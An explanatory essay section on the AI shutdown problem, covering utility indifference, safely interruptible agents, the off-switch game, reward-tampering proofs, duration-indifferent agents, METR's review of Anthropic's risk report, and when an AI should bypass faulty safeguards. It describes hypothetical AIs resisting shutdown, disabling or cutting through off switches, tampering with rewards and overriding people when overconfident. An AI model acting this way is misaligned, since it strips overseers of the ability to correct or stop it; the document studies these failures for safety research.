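The motive to finish the task keeps reappearing in new places, and Arbital calls putting the principle into practice a major open problem. Three proposals try to address this motive more systematically.

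### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that Nate Soares and colleagues examined in 2015, compensates the AI for being switched off. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the AI chooses the action with the highest expected score. If finishing a task scores 10 and being switched off scores 2, the AI would sacrifice up to 8 points to prevent shutdown. If its designers add 8 points to the score for shutdown, both outcomes score 10 and the AI gains nothing by interfering.

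The compensation for being switched off has to match what the AI expects to lose. If it expects to lose 8 points, compensation of 7 would leave it a small reason to resist, and 9 would give it a reason to get itself switched off. As its expectations change during the task, the compensation has to change too.

An AI that is indifferent to shutdown also has no reason to protect its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, Soares and colleagues could make the AI indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. If the quickest way to lay a cable is to cut through the switch's wiring, and this improves the result even slightly, the AI will cut the wiring. It doesn't object to shutdown, but the safeguard obstructs its task, just as a machine guard can obstruct a fitter's work.

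Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* raises a related problem with AIs that rewrite their own code or build other programs. An AI that doesn't care about a safety feature would tend to leave it out of the next version, so it needs to want, at least to some degree, to keep the feature.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) deals with a motive that an AI might pick up from experience. If people keep interrupting an AI that learns by trial and error, and each interruption reduces its reward, it may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the button used to interrupt it. The paper looks for learning methods that don't teach an AI to do this.

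Suppose a robot can earn 10 points by cleaning a corridor or 8 by cleaning a storeroom. Half the time when it enters the corridor, someone stops it and it earns nothing. The two standard learning methods that Orseau and Armstrong discuss handle these interruptions differently.

- **Sarsa** learns from the actions that actually follow, including those that people impose. It values entering the corridor at (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5 points, so the robot goes to the storeroom.
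- **Q-learning** assumes that the best available action will follow. It values the corridor at 10 points, as if nobody had interrupted, and the robot keeps going there.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Their result depends on treating an interruption as a forced change of action and on somewhat limiting how often people interrupt.

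The robot also learns nothing useful from the interruptions, so if people stopped it because the corridor floor was wet, it will try the corridor again next time. The proof covers only what an AI learns from past interruptions. An AI that can work out for itself that shutdown would prevent it from finishing still has a motive to avoid shutdown. Developers often train language-model agents on the actions the agents took, as Sarsa does, so they can't assume that their agents are safely interruptible.

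### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose giving the AI a reason to keep its off switch. In their model, a robot considering an action can go ahead, switch itself off, or tell a person what it intends to do and let them decide. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 or −12 to the person, with equal chances. Going ahead is worth

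(0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 12) = −1

on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows which case it is will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision gives it new information that it would lose by disabling the switch.

This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The last column shows how often the person could make the wrong choice before the robot would do as well without asking.

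| Chance that the action is good | Value of going ahead | Value of deferring | Gain over the next best option | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 5 | 5 | 45% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% sure it is right has a reason to ignore anybody who gets more than about one decision in 80 wrong. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly sure of itself will also ignore a competent adult.

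People who approve almost everything also weaken the incentive. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a person allowed every good action and stopped 13.6% of the bad ones, deferring in the 50% case would be worth

(0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 0.864 × 12) ≈ −0.18,

slightly worse than switching off. The robot would have no reason to ask such a person.

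Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. In the model, the person is also the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

The game's biggest assumption is that the robot is trying to do what is best for the person. Designers who could guarantee that would already have solved much of the problem. The game is more useful for showing that even a well-meaning AI may override people if it is too sure it knows what they want.

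### Newer proposals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a proof that no single reward function can meet all five criteria for a correctable ("corrigible") AI that the paper takes from Soares and colleagues. The proof concerns a class of environments in which the AI can take two actions besides its normal ones. One switches the AI off, after which it earns nothing. The other tampers with its rewards, so that every later step earns a constant reward more than twice as large as any it could normally earn. An AI that maximises its total reward therefore has a reason to tamper.

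The proof rules out a reward function that works in all those environments, but a particular AI may have no way to change its rewards. The proof also doesn't rule out designs that treat safety and the task as separate goals and always put safety first.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have no preference about how long they run. An agent with no preference for a longer run has no reason to resist being switched off early. In the tests, which Thorstad describes, agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game longer. The training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had, and for choosing short and long games about equally often. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

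Thorstad objects that a longer run is often better. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, an ordinary agent collects 100 coins and an indifferent one averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem, but their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss because it compares each game with the best possible game of the same length. The loss would be smaller where people decide how long the agent runs, because they can leave it on. But a delivery robot that doesn't care how long it runs may not recharge its battery.

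### Low risk because of limited abilities

Designers can't yet show that an AI has the goals they intended, so judgements about risk depend on other evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. They work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

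METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk. METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but redacted nothing.

Yudkowsky suggests testing an AI by asking whether it would cause a disaster if it suddenly became all-powerful. If its designers don't know, they are relying on the limits of what it can do to prevent one. METR didn't find that Anthropic's models would fail such a test, but its review gives little reason to be confident that they would pass.

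Limited ability is a temporary reason for confidence. In 2025, METR cited limited ability when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is likewise that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a separate danger, that AI will speed up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

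### When the safeguard is wrong

An AI with no motive to bypass safeguards will also leave faulty ones in place. Safeguards sometimes fail, as Chernobyl's emergency shutdown and Piper Alpha's emergency procedure did.

Arbital suggests an AI could notice a damaged off switch, tell its programmers and, if nobody responds, try to repair it. But this is a good idea only if the programmers are fairly sure the AI won't substitute its own idea of what an off switch should do. For practical purposes, Arbital's preferred design is an AI that leaves safety measures alone and has no incentive to change how they work. Reporting a fault and waiting fits this design, and still lets people authorise a bypass.

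The case for waiting is strong even if the AI is good at spotting faults. Suppose safeguards block it 1,000 times, 10 of those blocks are faulty, and it judges 95% of cases correctly. If it bypassed every safeguard it judged faulty, it would bypass about 59, of which about 50 would be working properly. An AI trying to finish its task may also be too quick to judge safeguards faulty. If it reports them instead, someone has to check about 50 unnecessary reports to find nine or ten real faults, which wastes time but seldom leads to disaster.

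Waiting can be dangerous too, for example if an agent has shut one valve in a plant and a faulty interlock keeps it from opening another. If somebody qualified is always on call, the AI could ask them to approve a departure, as the emergency rule for American nuclear plants requires. Otherwise, before the job starts, its designers need to give it a way to stop safely partway through, as they would for a machine whose guard might open halfway through a cut.
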